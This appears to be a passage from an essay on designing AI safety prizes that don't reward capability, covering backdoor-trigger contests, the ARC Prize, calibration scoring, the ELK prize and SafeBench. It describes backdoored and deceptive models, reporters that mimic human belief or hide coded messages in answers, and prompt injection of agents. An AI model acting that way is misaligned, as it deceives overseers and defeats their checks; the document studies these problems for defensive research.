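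These rules held capability constant well, but the contest mostly rewarded finding any triggers that produced the target output, whether or not they were the planted ones. The ranking averaged recall, which measured how closely an entrant's triggers matched the planted ones, and attack success, which measured whether the entrant's triggers produced the target output. Maloyan and colleagues report that the best methods reached a recall of about 0.16, comparable to guessing sentences that resemble the known triggers. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a recall of 0.14 for random guessing and 0.167 for the best run of one leading method, though that run's attack success was 0.987.

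Anyone who knows the target output can search for an input that forces the model to produce it, and such inputs exist whether or not somebody planted them. With those two figures, a team would average 0.58, nearly all of it from attack success. That result is useful for understanding how easily people can steer a language model, but it doesn't provide the trojan detector a funder wanted.

*Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at the 2024 SaTML conference that used five versions of Llama 2, each trained with a secret string that made it comply with harmful requests. Entrants had to find a string for each model that made its answers as harmful as possible. A separate model scored the answers, with lower scores meaning more harm. Summed over the five models, the scores were 12.0 with no string added and −37.7 with the secret strings. The winner scored −33.4.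 The runner-up scored −29.7 and recovered one of the secret strings exactly. The contest drew 12 valid submissions and offered $7,000 in prizes.

The top two teams noticed that all five models started from the same base. A language model reads text as tokens (words or fragments of words) and stores a list of numbers for each one. The teams compared these lists across the five models and looked for the tokens whose lists differed most, since training on a secret string tends to shift the numbers for the tokens in it. The third-placed team used an evolutionary search instead and scored only −20.4. Rando and colleagues point out that a real defender is unlikely to have several models with the same base and different backdoors. By supplying five, the organisers gave the teams a clue that made the winning methods look more useful than they are.

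The European Space Agency's 2025 contest gave entrants a similar clue, but with better reason. Kotowski, Shendy and colleagues (2026, *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models*) supplied 45 models that forecast spacecraft readings, each with one planted trigger, and the clean model from which they had made all 45. Operators retrain such models regularly, so someone checking an update for tampering could well have the earlier version. Participants had to reconstruct the shape of each trigger. The prizes came to only $1,000, but 217 teams entered, against at most 26 for the trigger-finding track in 2023. This may be partly because the models have only about 12.7 million parameters, few enough that almost anyone could work on them.

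### A floor under usefulness

Even when entrants are given the model, they can score well on safety by making it useless. Wiping the model's weights removes every trojan, and making it refuse every request prevents every harmful answer. A usefulness floor rules out these methods by requiring a minimum score on ordinary tasks.

A floor on performance can make an easy contest hard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews a US intelligence research programme that ran a series of trojan contests. From 2022 the programme asked teams to remove trojans as well as detect them, while changing the model's accuracy as little as possible. Removal would have been trivial if the programme had ignored accuracy, but removing a trojan completely without damaging ordinary performance remains an unsolved problem.

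If the rules set a minimum for usefulness, a team gains nothing from making M better at ordinary tasks once it has met that minimum. Adding usefulness to the score instead would reward capability again, because the team could earn points for that improvement.

Entrants will probably give up as much usefulness as the floor allows. If M scores 70 on ordinary tasks and the floor is 60, the organiser should expect winning entries to score close to 60. Entrants will also give up any usefulness the floor doesn't test. The floor should therefore be close to M's own score and use tasks entrants haven't seen. These should include harmless requests that look harmful, since a model that refuses too readily will fail those first.

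The 2023 challenge's second track, in which entrants had to get a supplied model to misbehave, used a related safeguard. The organisers gave credit for diversity to encourage varied attacks, but random text is very diverse. Mazeika announced that the combined score would weight diversity by success rate, so that random inputs would score low. Multiplying the two measures, instead of adding them, stops a team from making up for failure on one with a high score on the other. The organisers also decided to check 500 attacks from each leading team by hand, which made it harder to win by fooling an automatic scorer.

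### Limiting compute and outside models

On a fixed model, a team with more computing power can often beat one with a better idea. The team might have the model write a thousand answers to every question and pick the safest, which improves the score without teaching anyone much. An equal-compute rule gives each entry the same machines and time.

The best evidence that a contest can enforce such a rule comes from the ARC Prize, which pays for progress on the ARC-AGI reasoning tests and has no connection with the Alignment Research Center. It rewards capability, the opposite of a safety funder's aim, but its rules are worth copying. Entrants submit code that runs on the contest platform without internet access, so no entry can use a commercial model online. ARC Prize (2026) also requires teams to publish their code before they receive their official scores on the private test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2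 Competition* (2026) lists further conditions for a first prize of $425,000, including an interview and a check on the type of solution.

The 2025 results suggest that the limits affected who won. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025* that the winning entry scored 24% at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. Outside the contest, a system built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $31 per task. ARC Prize (2025) lists Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model used on its own, at 37.6% and $2.20 per task. The comparison is rough because the organisers keep their fully private tasks away from commercial systems, which they test on a separate set. Still, without the limits, the prize would very likely have gone to someone spending many times as much per task.

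But a limit on compute doesn't hold capability constant if entrants can choose the model. In the 2026 contest, the top score rose to 91.25%, and four teams passed 85%. One of the strongest entries, which scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard, used an open model with 176 billion parameters. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) explains how the entry fitted this model onto four modest graphics chips by removing parts of it and storing many of the remaining weights in three bits each. Frieder credits many design and training choices rather than any single one, so it's hard to tell how much of the year's progress came from better open models. Methods clearly mattered too, since Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard.

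All of this counts as success for a capability prize, but a safety prize with the same rules would have paid teams for picking a better open model and compressing it well. An equal-compute rule therefore works best when added to a fixed-model rule. It also needs to cover work done before the final run, because otherwise a team can use unlimited compute on training in advance and submit only the low-compute result.

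### Hidden tests and attackers who adapt

Most of these contests kept the final test hidden so that nobody could train on it. This helps less when the hidden questions closely resemble the public ones. While checking a version of Gemini 3, the ARC Prize team noticed that the model referred to the colours used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. They took this as strong evidence that the model's training had included a lot of ARC material. If a safety benchmark has been public for a few years, models could likewise be well prepared for its hidden questions without having seen them.

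Security contests can go further and have people devise new attacks on each entry. Ren and colleagues found that tests with a fixed set of attacks often measure capability. One such test, AdvGLUE, consists of language tasks that researchers altered with typos and paraphrases to fool an older model. Once models are no longer fooled by these changes, the altered tasks are only slightly harder versions of the originals. AdvGLUE's capabilities correlation was 65.5%, close to the 61.7% for the unaltered tasks.

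The contrast is sharper for image models. Scores on a fixed collection of difficult photographs had a correlation of 97.9% with general accuracy, compared with −41.8% for scores against an attack that computes a new distortion for each model. All the image models in that comparison had already been trained against attacks, so the second figure may not apply to ordinary ones. The evidence from language models is weaker still, because the jailbreak tests with low correlations reused attacks prepared on other models and so weren't truly adaptive.

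Under adaptive attack, an entry's score depends on the attackers as well as the defence. Two entries are comparable only if they face equally skilled attackers with the same time and computing power, and a defence can look strong because nobody tried hard to break it. An organiser could have the same attackers work on every entry in random order and pay them for each success. The contest would still need to set a minimum standard of usefulness.

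### Taking capability out of the metric

Sometimes the organiser can remove the capability term from the metric itself. The clearest example is calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. A common way to score confidence is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If a(c) is the share of answers that are right among those with confidence c, the Brier score splits into two parts:

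Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c)(1 − a(c))

The first part is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, is small when a(c) is close to 0 or 1, so a model can reduce it by being right nearly all the time.

| Model | Stated confidence | Share right | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but overconfident | Always 100% | 90% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
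| Weaker, always gives its average | Always 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Weaker, knows which answers are shaky | 90% on half, 30% on half | 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The overconfident model has the best Brier score and the worst calibration. Ren and colleagues found the same pattern in real chat models, where Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. RMS calibration error, which is the square root of the first part alone, had a 20.1% correlation with accuracy. A prize for the best Brier score across models would in effect reward accuracy.

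Ren and colleagues therefore recommend RMS calibration error, both for comparing models and for comparing methods on one model. I expect the second use to cause problems in a prize.

The last two rows of the table both have a calibration error of zero, although only one of the models gives its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones. An entrant scored on calibration error could therefore win by attaching the same confidence to every answer, much like the program that always gives the same verdict. The Brier score distinguishes the two models. If the organiser supplies the model, freezes its answers and lets entrants change only the confidence attached to them, accuracy can't vary, so the usual objection to the Brier score no longer applies.

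Few safety properties can be split this neatly. Nobody has a formula, for example, that divides honesty into a part that comes from knowledge and a part that doesn't. For most metrics, the organiser will therefore have to rely on the contest rules to hold capability constant.

### Will the rules hold?

Ren and colleagues are sceptical of such rules. Researchers have often agreed to hold the model constant when they compare safety methods, but these norms "have historically been weak". Early work on whether image models can handle corrupted images used metrics that controlled for capability, but later work shifted towards tests whose scores correlate with it. The norm has lasted better in research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Ren and colleagues expect that once a safety metric becomes popular, the pressure to raise scores by any means will lead researchers to abandon such norms. They prefer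 metrics that control for capability by design.

A prize organiser can enforce its rules by refusing to pay entrants who break them. A research community lacks that power, since researchers who ignore its norms can still publish. The ARC Prize ran entries offline and required teams to publish their code before being paid, and thousands of teams accepted those terms.

The organiser's power to enforce rules ends with the contest. Companies also report ARC-AGI scores outside the prize, where they can use any model and any budget. The ARC Prize team tests commercial models in a standard set-up so that people can compare them fairly, but the 100% score for GPT-6.2 Astra came from a different set-up. A safety prize could make a benchmark famous in the same way, and companies could then advertise high scores that didn't come from safety work. An organiser who expects people to keep using the benchmark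 after the contest has good reason to follow Ren and colleagues' advice on metrics as well as enforce the rules.

### Do winning methods work on stronger models?

A fixed-model rule rewards whatever works on the chosen model M, which is usually small and somewhat old by the time the contest ends. The funder presumably cares more about later models.

The US trojan programme offers the most direct evidence, because it ran for years and covered many kinds of model. Reese and colleagues describe two main ways to detect a trojan. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast and worked best on smaller models, but was much less effective on large, complex ones, where a trojan's traces are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion works backwards to the input that sets the trojan off. It needs far more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach,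 especially as the models grew. A prize judged only on small models could easily have gone to weight analysis, the method that scales less well.

Techniques that worked on image models often failed on language models until the teams did a lot of extra work. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models.

The language-model contests can't settle the matter because their models were small. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between forcing an output and finding the planted trigger will widen as models grow, but leaves testing this on larger models to future work. Ren and colleagues give a more general reason for doubt, which is that AI methods that do best with a fixed amount of computing power have tended to lose out later to methods that make good use of additional computing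 power.

An organiser can reduce the risk by supplying several sizes of the same model. The 2023 challenge had two sizes but ran a separate contest for each. It could have required one method to work on both, then tested the leading entries on a third, larger model that no entrant had seen. Paying for the gain on the largest model would favour methods whose benefit grows with scale, or at least doesn't shrink. The strongest models belong to companies that don't release their weights, so a developer would have to run the winning methods on those models in-house. The organiser should get a developer's agreement to do this before announcing the prize.

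## The eliciting latent knowledge prize: judging proposals by counterexample

Some safety problems do not yet have results that can be scored. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, which then had two researchers, ran a contest on one of these. People sent in written proposals for training a model to report what it knows, and the organisers judged each one by trying to describe a situation in which it would fail. Because entrants did not submit models, they could not win by having a better one.

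### The diamond and the camera

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows, including where people cannot check. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain it with an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault's machinery is too complicated for its owner to operate. The system relies on a model called the predictor. Given the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, the predictor predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

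Some sequences look good only because they interfere with the camera. The predictor can't get that footage right unless its internal calculations somehow reflect the interference. In this sense, it contains information about the problem that the people watching the footage don't have.

Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that can use the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in cases they can't judge.

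But two different reporters would do equally well in that training. A direct translator converts the predictor's model of the room into human terms and answers from that. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage and gives that as its answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
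|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops a thief | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief fakes the camera's picture and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can reliably label only cases where both reporters give the same answers, such as the thefts in full view and the failed thefts. Training may even favour the human simulator, because when a person mislabels an example, the simulator reproduces the mistake and training penalises the translator for answering correctly.

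This isolates the honesty that the foundation in the truthful-chatbot example wanted to pay for. The predictor already has the information about the theft, and teaching it more facts wouldn't make the reporter more honest.

### A game with prizes

Christiano and colleagues study the problem as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible world in which that training could produce a dishonest reporter. The builder can try to argue that such a world is impossible, but one convincing counterexample is enough to reject the proposal.

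The breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that it knows the right answer. Nobody involved had a formal definition of what a model knows, so Christiano and colleagues rely on cases too clear to dispute, such as a model that correctly predicts the effects of swapping the diamond for a fake but still reports that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues often make their cases precise by supposing that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The human's network might have one variable for the diamond's location, while the predictor's has a variable for what occupies each point in space. An honest reporter would search through the points until it found the diamond. Real models are surely messier, but the researchers see no reason why a method that worked on those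 models should fail on a Bayes net.

Under the rules in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry won at least $5,000 if it survived every counterexample on a published list, even if the organisers could break it with a new one. They offered up to $50,000 for a proposal they hadn't considered, if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. They offered sums in between for promising ideas they had already considered, for new counterexamples, and for work that clarified the problem. Entrants could also send a rough outline and ask whether it was likely to qualify.

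The list of counterexamples could grow during the contest. When several people sent in similar ideas, the organisers could publish the idea, with credit, alongside a counterexample that later entries had to handle. Before the contest opened, they had already given four people retroactive prizes of between $1,000 and $5,000 for earlier suggestions, and added the counterexamples to those suggestions to the list.

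The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* examines several early ideas. One was to install extra cameras whose footage the predictor never had to predict, and show that footage to the people labelling the examples. But a human simulator could learn to predict the extra footage too, and then report what a person would conclude from all the footage.

Another idea was to run experiments afterwards, and treat a situation as suspicious if a short series of actions could make it look suspicious. But an AI system can also plant evidence of tampering in a room where nothing happened. Suppose it takes N steps to expose tampering that took 10N + 100 steps. Tampering that took 200 steps can then be exposed in 10, but tampering that took 2,100 steps needs 200. If planting false evidence takes little more than 100 steps, the room with 2,100 steps of tampering looks less suspicious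 than the room where nothing happened.

An organiser who breaks entries this way designs an attack for each proposal, as adaptive attackers do against a working defence, but on paper. Preparing for the published list therefore isn't enough to make a method safe, though the list does determine what an entrant has to survive to win the smallest prize.

### What an entry had to survive

The list described a hard case with nine features. Entrants had to propose a method that worked when all nine were present, or argue that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other. Most features were included because they defeat a method that otherwise looks reasonable.

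| Feature of the hard case | Method it defeats |
|---|---|
| The predictor's concepts are so unlike human ones that translation is very complicated, while the human picture of the world is much simpler | Favouring the simpler reporter |
| Each human concept depends on a large share of an enormous predictor, while working out what a person would believe is easy | Favouring the faster reporter |
| The predictor can sometimes tell what people will believe before it has worked out the truth | Favouring a reporter that draws on early stages of the predictor's calculation |
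| The predictor is enormous but has a short description, much as a few physical laws govern countless atoms | Favouring a reporter that works with only one predictor |
| Tampering can leave no trace that people could find, even with later experiments | Adding sensors or running tests |
| Undetectable tampering has nothing recognisable in common with detectable tampering | Looking for resemblances to clumsier attempts |

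The size of the predictor matters when training favours simpler reporters by penalising complexity. Such training might seem likely to produce a translator rather than a human simulator, because a translator for one kind of question only has to find a few concepts inside the predictor, while a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the world.

Let H be the complexity of the human simulator and T(n) the complexity of the direct translator for a predictor of size n. The penalty favours the translator only while

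T(n) < H

H depends on how people think, so it stays the same as the predictor grows, while T(n) can keep rising. Finding the people in a room may be easy if the predictor reasons about solid objects, but it gets harder with molecules and harder still with atoms or fields. Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit to this, so for a large enough predictor the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two.

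Favouring faster reporters came closer to working. The predictor has already done most of the reasoning about what happened, and a translator can reuse it, while a human simulator has to start from the footage. The translator's advantage could grow as the predictor grows. The counterexample works only if the simulator's reasoning is fairly easy in every training case, and Christiano and colleagues left open whether someone could design training data that made it hard.

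The feature about short descriptions counters a cleverer penalty. A human simulator needs only the predicted footage, so it would work with many different predictors, and training could penalise reporters that do. But a dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty by checking whether it was attached to the expected predictor and outputting nonsense if it wasn't. This check adds very little complexity when the predictor has a short description.

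### Why a stronger model doesn't help

The organisers could assume a predictor of any size when looking for counterexamples, and more methods failed against larger ones. Entrants therefore couldn't defend a proposal by saying that next year's models would be better, because better models would make the problem harder.

The problem statement also stops people from winning by making the predictor worse. Christiano and colleagues require the finished model to predict about as well as the original, run about as fast, and take a similar amount of computation to train. These requirements set a usefulness floor. A model trained only to predict what people would predict would avoid ELK because it would have no hidden knowledge, but it would also lose whatever made the original better than people.

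This requirement ruled out some natural proposals. One entrant suggested rewarding the predictor for using concepts that people can easily recognise. The organisers replied that the best predictor might use incomprehensible concepts, in which case a developer who skipped the reward would have the better product. They were more willing to accept added training costs for the reporter. If training it cost 10% as much as training the predictor, they would tolerate a method that doubled this to 20%.

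Proposals that relied only on better training data had to meet a higher standard. Christiano and colleagues had already worked through several, including one in which a person operates the vault and tries to fool a second person who is watching. The operator knows what happened and can label the example correctly. Suppose the operator exploits one of a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The observer may well miss it, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong. A reporter that imitates someone patient enough to check all hundred flaws gets it right, but will still miss an attack based on physics that no person understands.

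Stronger AI assistants could teach people some of that physics, but the same argument applies. Training assistants to explain everything the predictor knows may cost far more than training the predictor. Christiano and colleagues compare a model that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. As long as some of the predictor's knowledge remains unexplained, a reporter can imitate the best-informed people available and still be dishonest about what they don't know. The organisers therefore encouraged entrants to look for methods that depend on a model's internal structure as well as its answers.

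These rules completely closed the entered-model route. They didn't address the research-tool route, though AI systems in early 2022 were not much help with theory of this kind. Spillover was also possible, because a model that reliably reports its latent knowledge would probably be a better product. But the organisers paid nothing extra for that, and a proposal couldn't win by improving the predictor.

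### Rewarding answers that vary

Many entrants tried to exploit the fact that the same footage can come from different worlds. The diamond may be safe, or somebody may have hacked the camera and stolen the diamond. A human simulator gives the same answer in both cases, because a person would see the same thing, while a direct translator gives different answers. So these entrants proposed rewarding a reporter when its answers were hard to predict from the footage, or when they changed with the predictor's internal state.

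The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* explains that a reporter can earn this reward by answering at random. The reporter picks one of the worlds that a person would consider possible after seeing the footage. It uses the predictor's internal state as its source of randomness, much as it could use the last digits of a clock.

Suppose the diamond is missing in one in ten of the situations that produce a particular piece of footage, and a careful person would also put the chance at one in ten. The translator answers "no" exactly when the diamond is missing. The random reporter also answers "no" a tenth of the time, but regardless of whether the diamond is there. Their answers are equally unpredictable from the footage, with about 0.47 bits of entropy per answer, so both earn the same reward. But when the diamond is missing, the random reporter answers "no" only one time in ten.

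This counterexample was already on the list, so the best entries of this kind received honourable mentions of $1,000.

### Rewarding answers that help another AI

Random answers are useless, which suggested rewarding the reporter for useful ones. The most popular approach was to train a second AI model to use the reporter's answers for some task, usually guessing the predictor's internal state, and to reward the reporter when the second model succeeded. Honest answers about the room should help the second model, and if its computing power is limited, it shouldn't be able to make sense of random answers.

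The reporter can still help the second model by hiding a code in its answers. If there are eight equally natural ways to say "yes", ten answers can carry 30 bits, enough to pick out one of about a billion internal states, whereas ten honest yes-or-no answers carry at most 10 bits. The reporter could also encode information in invented answers to questions that people can't settle. The organisers thought such channels were almost always available, and gave only honourable mentions to entries that failed in this way.

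Better entries tried to block the code by removing differences in wording or allowing only a few possible answers, and by requiring the answers to be consistent with one another so that the reporter couldn't invent each one separately.

The organisers then also had to assume that the reporter chooses a complete imaginary world that fits everything a person could check, and hides its message in the details that remain open, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. An entrant could exclude questions as irrelevant as that one. But where people suspect tampering, they can no longer tell from the footage what is going on in the room, and many relevant details are open too. These include whether anyone has tampered with the camera, so the reporter would answer that question in whatever way best encoded its message.

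It isn't obvious that a reporter could do this with a practical amount of computation, so the organisers treated it as a substantial extra assumption and awarded these entries full prizes. Of two entries built on the same idea, one could therefore earn $1,000 and the other at least $5,000, depending on how much the organisers had to assume to construct a counterexample.

Sam Marks won $20,000 for proposing to penalise sudden changes in answers during training. A thief might slide a fake picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until the picture goes up between two frames and no person can see it happen. A human simulator suddenly changes its answer at that attempt, although almost nothing about the theft has changed. The organisers' counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word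 "not" barely alters a sentence but greatly changes its meaning, so an honest translator would also have to change its answer suddenly.

### What $274,000 bought

The organisers received 197 proposals. They awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The full prizes averaged about $7,800. Nobody won $50,000, and every winning proposal had a counterexample.

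The number, quality and similarity of the entries surprised the organisers. Most entries explored approaches that the organisers had also considered. The results list 29 people or teams across six winning families of ideas, with one person appearing twice. The funder paid 16 of the 29 for roughly the same idea, which was to make the reporter useful to another AI.

That is poor value if the aim is new ideas, but it makes more sense here because the contest was also meant to teach people the method and find researchers to hire. The organisers said in the rules that they weren't only trying to reward ideas new to them. Jacob Hilton, a winner in the first round, was working for the Alignment Research Center by 2026, when he helped organise its next contest, though he might have joined anyway.

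### Disputes over the judging

The organisers kept full discretion over the prizes and admitted that the rules weren't entirely precise. Afterwards they said their standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and that they had surely made mistakes they didn't have time to correct. They also warned that failing to win didn't consistently mean an idea lacked value.

The average payment appears to have fallen during the contest. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, the organisers awarded $70,000 for the 30 proposals that arrived before 14 January, or about $2,300 per proposal. If the final totals include that round, the remaining 167 proposals earned about $1,200 each. Stricter judging, the growing list of counterexamples, or stronger researchers entering early could explain the drop. Holden Karnofsky's proposals would have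 earned $15,000, but he couldn't collect it because his seat on the Center's board was a conflict of interest.

Deciding whether a counterexample is new can be difficult. Several entries penalised reporters for using too much of the predictor's internal state. Some of these had a counterexample that was technically new but had the same structure as an old one, and the organisers acknowledged that it was unclear whether such entries deserved a prize. Most of them also contained something else that was harder to break, so the organisers usually didn't have to decide.

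One entrant challenged a result in public. The disputed proposal trained a model to work backwards from a question Q and an answer A to the predictor's internal state z. To answer a new question, it would try every possible answer and choose the one that made the actual state most likely:

P(A | Q, z) ∝ P(A | Q) × P(z | Q, A)

The organisers had grouped this proposal with those that reward usefulness to another AI. The entrant argued that the objection about hidden codes didn't apply, because this model learns to match the real distribution of internal states and gains nothing by hiding extra information in an answer. After several exchanges, the organiser replying realised they had been looking at a different entry by the same person. The organiser agreed that the proposal seemed more promising than those that hidden codes could defeat, and sketched another counterexample, not yet in a precise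 form.

The outcome of the exchange depended on one expert reading the right document and understanding what its author meant, a weakness that a numerical score wouldn't have. But the public discussion also exposed the misunderstanding, which would probably have remained if the judging had been private.

Vague terms can also discourage people from entering. The organisers originally reserved the right to close the contest early, and one prospective entrant said this made them hesitate to put in the work. The organisers eventually accepted entries until 15 February.

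### Is the worst case too strict?

The organisers judged proposals on paper, without asking for code or experiments. They claimed only that each failure they described was possible, so they could reject a method that worked on every existing model by describing a model on which it could fail, even if nobody would ever build that model.

Christiano and colleagues accepted this for two main reasons. They worried a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. They also expected theory to move faster, since a researcher can examine many training strategies on paper in the time it takes to implement one.

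Some readers thought the standard excluded the best approaches. One argued that many different internal workings can always produce the same behaviour, so any solution has to rely on particular facts about how a model is built, which a method meant for all models can't do. Another said that requiring a method to cover almost any architecture and any question made the problem unsolvable, and they wouldn't attempt it. An organiser answered that a method limited to transformers, the design behind today's language models, would still be interesting.

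Mark Xu, one of the organisers, said they would relax the problem only after finding a fundamental reason why it couldn't be solved. Christiano and colleagues had also argued that searching for a solution was worthwhile even if they never found one, because it would reveal where the best available methods fail and what to watch for in experiments. The prize rules allowed for partial progress, since forcing the organisers to find one new counterexample was enough to win.

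These replies defend partial progress towards a worst-case solution, but not practical methods with known flaws. Extra cameras, for example, would presumably catch many real thefts, and the organisers accepted that such ideas might work in practice. The ELK prize avoided rewarding capability partly by ignoring how well methods work today. A funder who wants practical methods needs a different contest, which would have to test them on actual models, so the choice of model would matter again.

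### What became of ELK

In 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. After the contest Xu put the chance of solving the whole problem at about one in three. The Alignment Research Center later described its research as trying to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a network computes its outputs, with formal verification, which proves properties of software. By 2026 its main goal was to find a more efficient way to estimate a network's behavior than running it on random inputs.

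Other researchers have studied the question in real language models. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes one such project and notes that the most common way to find out what a model has learned is still to ask it in some form. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe another's internal state in words, and a second to reconstruct that state from the description. This method resembles the most popular idea in the ELK contest, and the organisers' worry about hidden codes applies to it too.

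Cadenza Labs' summer 2026 contest, *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), measures progress on a related problem. Teams build lie detectors for a supplied set of language models that have been trained or prompted to lie in various ways. Because the models are supplied, the contest doesn't reward teams for making more capable ones. But to score a detector, the organisers have to know when a model is lying, so the contest can't directly test the cases ELK is about, in which people can't tell.

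The Alignment Research Center returned to prizes in 2026 with a contest that it could score. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the center asks for programs that estimate the average output of a randomly initialised neural network from its weights, within a fixed amount of computation. The safety argument is that a highly intelligent system might recognise a test and behave well during it, so people would need to learn about its behaviour from its internals. The organisers hope to master random networks first and then adapt the methods to each step of training. In a footnote, they describe their earlier prizes as either more educational or less central to their research.

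The new score has also had problems. The organisers hoped for methods that analyse the weights, but AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods in the $50,000 first phase were mostly variations on running the network and averaging the results. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, made the networks wider and shallower for the $100,000 second phase so that methods that analyse the weights would be more likely to succeed. Entries closed on 17 October.

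The Alignment Research Center still uses its own judgement to award one prize, for the method that most improves understanding. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set the amount at $10,000 in the first phase and $20,000 in the second. The prize also gives people a reason to explain their work. According to a participant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that had beaten their own, nearly all with no public explanation. After the 2022 contest, by contrast, the organisers published the ideas behind about 90% of the submissions, with the counterexamples that broke them.

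## Competitions for new safety benchmarks and for tasks where larger models do worse

A funder can also reward people for designing a safety benchmark rather than for doing well on one. Entrants submit a benchmark, so nobody can win by submitting a stronger model. The winning benchmark may still encourage capability work later, if developers find that the easiest way to raise their scores is to build more capable models. The organiser therefore has to judge each entry by what it will encourage once people start using it.

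SafeBench tried to deal with this by telling entrants to separate safety from capability. The Inverse Scaling Prize went further and paid only for tasks on which larger models did worse.

### SafeBench

Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, co-wrote the 2022 paper that urged safety researchers to measure their effect on capability. In the center's *Devising ML Metrics*, he argues that metrics drive machine learning, so people who want more work on a problem should create a benchmark for it.

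The Center for AI Safety accepted entries to its SafeBench competition from March 2024 to February 2025, with money from the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. It offered three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Benchmarks released before the launch couldn't win, but those published during the contest could. The rules required benchmarks to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities", in order to encourage safety "without also encouraging general advances in capabilities".

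*Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an online directory of contests, lists six criteria for judging benchmarks. Judges considered whether a benchmark clearly assessed safety and whether progress on it would be beneficial. They also looked for fine-grained results, ease of evaluation, suitable difficulty and working code. The last four criteria would make sense for any benchmark, including one that measured only capability.

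Nearly one hundred entries arrived, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* announced eight winners.

| Winner | Prize | What it contains | What improvement would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | 40 hacking tasks from professional competitions | A model is better at hacking |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | 97 tasks for AI agents and over 600 security tests | An agent is more useful, harder to attack, or both |
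| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | Many ways of planting backdoors in language models | Defenders are better at stopping them |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | 40 critical flaws in real web applications | An agent is better at exploiting flaws |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | 20,000 text prompts and 8,000 images for getting around safeguards | A model that handles images is harder to trick |
| Poser | $20,000 | 324 pairs of models, with one in each pair that only pretends to be aligned | A detection method is better at telling them apart |
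| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | Over 13,000 questions about what a model knows of itself and its circumstances | A model knows more about its own situation |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Biology lab protocols that contain errors | A model is better at correcting lab work |

Half the winners (Cybench, CVE-Bench, the Situational Awareness Dataset and BioLP-bench) measure skills that could make a model more dangerous. Together they received $110,000, or 44% of the prize money.

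### Did the winners follow the rule?

That depends on what "delineate" means. If a benchmark only has to make clear whether it measures safety or capability, Cybench passes easily, because nobody would mistake hacking skill for safety. But the stated purpose was to avoid encouraging general capability, and a developer trying to score high on Cybench would be making a model better at hacking. The criterion about beneficial progress is also ambiguous, since the judges could have counted either a lower score or better knowledge of the risk as progress.

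Poser is the clearest success. The benchmark supplies pairs of models, and entrants have to identify the deceptive model in each pair from its internals. Anyone who uses Poser therefore works under something close to a fixed-model rule. The benchmark controls for capability by design, as Ren and colleagues recommend.

AgentDojo is a benchmark for agents that use tools on data they can't trust, such as an assistant that handles somebody's banking. The main danger is prompt injection, in which text that the agent reads contains instructions from an attacker. According to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025), the benchmark records whether the agent completes the user's task and, separately, whether the attacker achieves a goal such as extracting private information. AgentDojo has to measure capability in order to measure safety, because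 otherwise an agent too weak to do anything would look perfectly secure.

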